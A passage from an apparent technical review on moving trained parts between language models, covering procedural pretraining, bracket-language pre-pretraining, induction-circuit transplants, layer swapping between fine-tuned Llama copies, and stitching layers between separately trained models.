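The combined model did reasonably well on all four tasks, which neither donor's part managed alone, but nearly all of the gains came from the attention weights. The MLPs made a large difference only on reversed addition, where numbers are written last digit first. That result is hard to distinguish from a random start because scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the combined model and 23 for the randomly initialized one.

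These models were also tiny, with two layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 16 numbers. After the transfer, every weight continued to train on ten million examples. The experiments therefore show that part of a trained model can be a good starting point for training another model, but not that the part works without further training.

### Larger models and molecules

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested the approach on ordinary training text. A model trained first on about two million tokens of procedural data reached its usual prediction error with 55% of the English web text it would otherwise need. The figure was 67% for code with comments and 86% for informal mathematics, the latter after about ten million procedural tokens. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters still benefited.

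The most useful part to copy depended on the material. Attention weights helped most for code without comments. MLPs helped most for English, and copying only them reduced the text needed to 42%. Full transfer worked best for material that mixes language with code or mathematics. The English result is puzzling because researchers usually think MLPs store facts, and procedural data contains none. It also means that the attention weights that helped so much with recall are not a general module for language.

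Jiang and colleagues also ruled out sharp attention alone as the explanation. Each head in their pretrained models focused on unusually few tokens, but rewarding this focus during ordinary training did not reproduce the benefit, so the heads have to attend to particular tokens.

Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, trained a transformer of about 44 million parameters on procedural tasks, then on molecules written as strings of symbols, and finally on predicting a chemical property. When the procedural task was reversing sequences, the error in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat fell by 4.8%. Starting instead from a published model trained on about 400 times as many molecules lowered the error by 5.35%.

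In a version without the middle stage, copying only the attention weights preserved the full benefit for reversal and two bracket tasks, while copying only the MLPs lost most of it. For a shortest-path task on graphs, neither part was enough alone, so the useful structure was probably spread over both. A neural cellular automaton gave no clear benefit with any kind of transfer. In the three-stage version, four of the five procedural tasks made predictions worse on FreeSolv, a dataset of only 642 molecules. This is hard to interpret because the published model also did worse there, by 12%.

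Transfer failed more clearly after too much procedural training. After 6,000 steps on brackets of 128 types, the error on the chemical task was 9.6% lower than from a random start, but after 24,000 steps it was 13.3% higher. By then the model had learned the brackets almost perfectly. Attention-only transfer generally suffered less from long training, which suggests that the MLPs specialise in the original task sooner. A part trained until it is very good at its original task may therefore transfer less well than one whose training stopped early.

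### Brackets before English

Training on a formal language before natural text is called pre-pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four formal languages in models with 160 million parameters:

| Formal language | Example | Effect on later prediction of English |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | Helped |
| Nested brackets of several types (k-Dyck) | ([{}]) | Helped |
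| Crossing brackets of several types (k-Shuffle Dyck) | ([{])} | Helped most |
| Exact copying | 123123 | Did not help |

They hypothesize that a useful formal language must have hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and must be easy for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer sequences. Crossing brackets satisfy both conditions. A model can check crossing brackets with only one running count per bracket type, which goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. Nested brackets of several types also require it to remember which type opened most recently. Exact copying has no hierarchy, but it improved the model's scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, as the other three languages did.

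In a model with 1 billion parameters, about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets reduced the total training data needed to reach the same prediction error by 33%, from 1.63 to 1.10 billion tokens. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. Artificial data with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples, but without the bracket rule, helped less.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model used the same attention heads for English as for brackets. After the bracket training, they searched for the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and replaced the output of the other half with its average. The model predicted English and judged grammar better with the selected heads than with randomly chosen halves, and much better than with the heads the search had rejected. It still did worse than the intact model,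 particularly on word forms.

The heads were therefore still important after the change of task, but they may not have kept their function. Bracket training organises some heads and may leave others close to random. English training could build on whichever heads are already organised, for example by reusing a head that attends to the previous token. To show that the heads treat a verb and its subject like a pair of brackets, researchers would need to trace what the heads attend to and what they copy.

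Later studies have also made the benefit look less reliable. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the gains appeared only with small amounts of natural text and depended on the random weights of the comparison model. It also cites a formal language that transfers better than crossing brackets even though it violates the hypothesis about what transformers can easily learn. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the approach in English and five other European languages, and the benefit did not hold consistently across languages, tokenizers and model sizes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) accepts that the benefit lasts, but not that it is a head start in grammar. Most of the changes it reports after training on crossing brackets are within the spread of its results.

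### Transplanting the induction circuit

These experiments all moved whole types of layers, whereas Fittschen and colleagues moved an identified circuit. They trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output layer and trained it on 30 million words of new English text. It ended with a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. The improvement must have come from the attention heads and MLPs, since the researchers had discarded everything tied to particular words.

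They suspected that the original 17.5-point gain came from the induction circuit. In this model, the circuit consists of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the first layer, which both kinds of head rely on. They copied these components into a random model before training it on the new text. They also tested the reverse, keeping the trained model and resetting only these components to random values. The table gives the share of the original gain that each version achieved.

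| Components | Copied into a random model | Reset in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The circuit makes up less than a tenth of the weights between the token vectors and the output layer but provides most of the benefit. Random heads from the same layers helped much less. The circuit heads also needed the first layer. Its MLP block adds nearly the same vector at every position, which the previous-token heads use to attend by position regardless of the words. These heads worked as before when the researchers replaced the block's output with its average.

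The researchers also built the circuit by hand, as others had done for curve detectors in InceptionV1. They measured a few statistics of the trained circuit, such as how strongly each head responds, and wrote matching weights into a model with random weights, without copying any trained ones. After the same training on new text, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5, slightly better than the model with all the trained weights. The circuit therefore transferred a way of matching and copying tokens, and knowledge of English played little part. Models first trained on German or Turkish also had a large head start on English.

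This is the best evidence that a language model's circuit can be moved to another model, but the benefit was temporary. Models that started from random weights formed their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, the advantage of the model with earlier English training had shrunk to 0.8%, which is within the noise. A model trained first on crossing brackets still had a 3% advantage at 300 million words, although it had no induction heads to pass on. The bracket training must have passed on something else, through an unknown mechanism.

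The receiving model was also untrained, so it had no established way of representing words that could conflict with the circuit. It could also adapt its other weights during the next 30 million words of training.

### Swapping layers between two copies of a model

Parts of one trained language model can be moved into another without further training if the models are closely related. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, wanted a model that could solve mathematical word problems in languages with few such problems to train on. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on problems in English and another on general instructions in the target language, such as translations and questions about a text. They used 30,000 to 40,000 examples for each copy.

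The mathematics copy kept its improvement when the researchers restored its first five and last two layers to their original values. Earlier research had found that such outer layers do most of the conversion between a particular language and the model's shared internal representation. The researchers therefore replaced the outer layers of the mathematics copy with those of the language copy. They made three copies of each kind, which gave nine pairs per language. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of translated school problems.

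| Language | Original model | Language copy | Mathematics copy | All weights averaged | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

Swapping clearly helped in Swahili and Telugu, the languages in which the mathematics copy was weakest. In Japanese, the result was four points below the mathematics copy's, possibly because the Japanese copies had learned little. Choosing the best number of layers for each language raised the average just above the mathematics copy's in Bengali but not in Japanese.

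Fine-tuning a single copy on both kinds of data gave 32.1% in Swahili, almost the same as swapping. The best swapped model reached 37.2% and the best jointly trained model 32.8%, but the researchers had nine swapped pairs to choose from, in several configurations, and only three jointly trained models.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) reports smaller gains from the method on four models and three languages. Average accuracy rose from 19.0% to 21.5% with swapping and to 20.4% with mixed data. Bandarkar and Peng also tested how far mathematics depends on the middle layers. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the models' scores in English by 1.7 points. Restoring the outer twelve layers to their original values left 1.4 points of that gain, while restoring the middle layers instead left only 0.5. This fits the idea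 of a division between language and mathematics, but the differences are small, and one would expect the middle layers to hold more of the gain anyway because there are more of them.

Swapping works because the two copies share an ancestor. If W₀ stands for a layer's original weights, the merged model has

W₀ + Δ_language in the outer layers and W₀ + Δ_mathematics in the middle layers,

where each Δ is the small change that fine-tuning made. The receiving model already contains almost all of the layer it receives, so the swap really moves only the changes. Bandarkar and Peng argue that such changes combine well because their effects nearly add up, as they would in a linear system. The first study tried blending the layers at each boundary to ease the transition, but this made no significant difference, probably because the short fine-tuning had hardly altered the vectors that pass between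 layers. The researchers expect that copies with longer training would need such a transition, and they don't know at what point two copies become too different to combine.

Sharing a base model may matter more than the choice of layers. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging the weights of a Mistral-7B model tuned for mathematics with those of copies tuned for other languages, throughout the network. The merged models beat both of their sources by 10–20% on translated problems, although nobody had assigned mathematics and language to different layers.

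Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, moved smaller pieces. They compared two related models on mathematics problems, found the weight matrices whose outputs differed most in size, and copied these from the better model to the weaker one. The pairs were Phi-3-mini with its updated version Phi-3.5-mini, and Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned version. In the best case for the Phi models, accuracy rose from 6% to 12%. But the test had only 50 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers, and the researchers used the same questions to choose the best number of matrices to copy. The models also had only 32 tokens to solve each problem and state the answer, so the copied weights may have made the weaker model answer sooner rather than calculate better.

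### Separately trained models

Nobody appears to have moved an identified circuit, such as the one for induction or for subject-verb agreement, between two separately trained language models. The main obstacle is that each model has its own internal coordinates. If the direction (1, 0) stands for plural nouns in model A but for past tense in model B, a head from A that responds to plural nouns would respond to past-tense verbs in B.

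If B's vectors were simply a rotated version of A's, the repair would be exact. Let R be the matrix that turns each of A's vectors into the corresponding vector of B, and let a head in A score two tokens by xᵀΩy. In B, the head needs the matrix RΩRᵀ instead of Ω, because

(Rx)ᵀ (RΩRᵀ) (Ry) = xᵀΩy.

The matrices that determine what the head copies need a similar correction. But real models differ by more than a rotation. Their vectors can have different lengths, and one model may represent distinctions that the other doesn't or split a single feature across several directions.

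A stitching layer tries to translate between two such models. In its simplest form it is a matrix S that researchers fit on texts that both models have read, by minimising

Σ ‖S aᵢ − bᵢ‖²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for the same token. To insert a part from A into the middle of B, they would need one map from B's coordinates into A's before the part and another map back after it. Models that split text into different tokens make even the first step harder, because the vectors no longer come in matching pairs.

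Moving a whole circuit has an advantage over moving a single head, because the links inside the circuit, such as the one between the previous-token heads and the induction heads, stay intact. Only the circuit's links to the rest of the model need translation. The transplant by Fittschen and colleagues shows why links between parts matter, since the six heads achieved little without the first layer that supplies their input.

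How well a trained part works in another model can depend on translation between the two models' coordinates. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) copied single blocks from a model trained on children's stories into models trained on code, without translation, and measured how well the receiving models' activations matched human brain data. Only two of 360 comparisons showed a significant change, and those went in opposite directions. The paper warns that this does not prove the blocks carry nothing, since each had to work with the receiving model's coordinates and with vectors on a different scale.

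*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) had more success by translating vectors between models. The experiment used a linear map to convert token vectors from one of three separately trained models, then substituted them for many of Gemma-3-4B's input token vectors, without further training of either model. Gemma could still do the test tasks with the converted vectors, but its performance fell to chance with an unaligned or random map. Some information can therefore be moved between separately trained models. But the token vectors are only a lookup table with one entry per token. A circuit must also react correctly to vectors that the receiving model computes as it reads, and later layers must be able to use its output. The paper also finds that linear maps connect models only within the subspaces that their training covered.

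A stitching layer can also make a transplant look better than it is. If researchers train the layer on the task, it may learn to do the task or to use the receiving model's own abilities. To prevent this, they would have to fit the layer on unrelated text and then leave it unchanged. They would also need to remove the receiving model's own version of the circuit before inserting the new one. Almost any trained language model already has induction heads, so without that step it could continue a repeated sequence even if the transplanted circuit did nothing.
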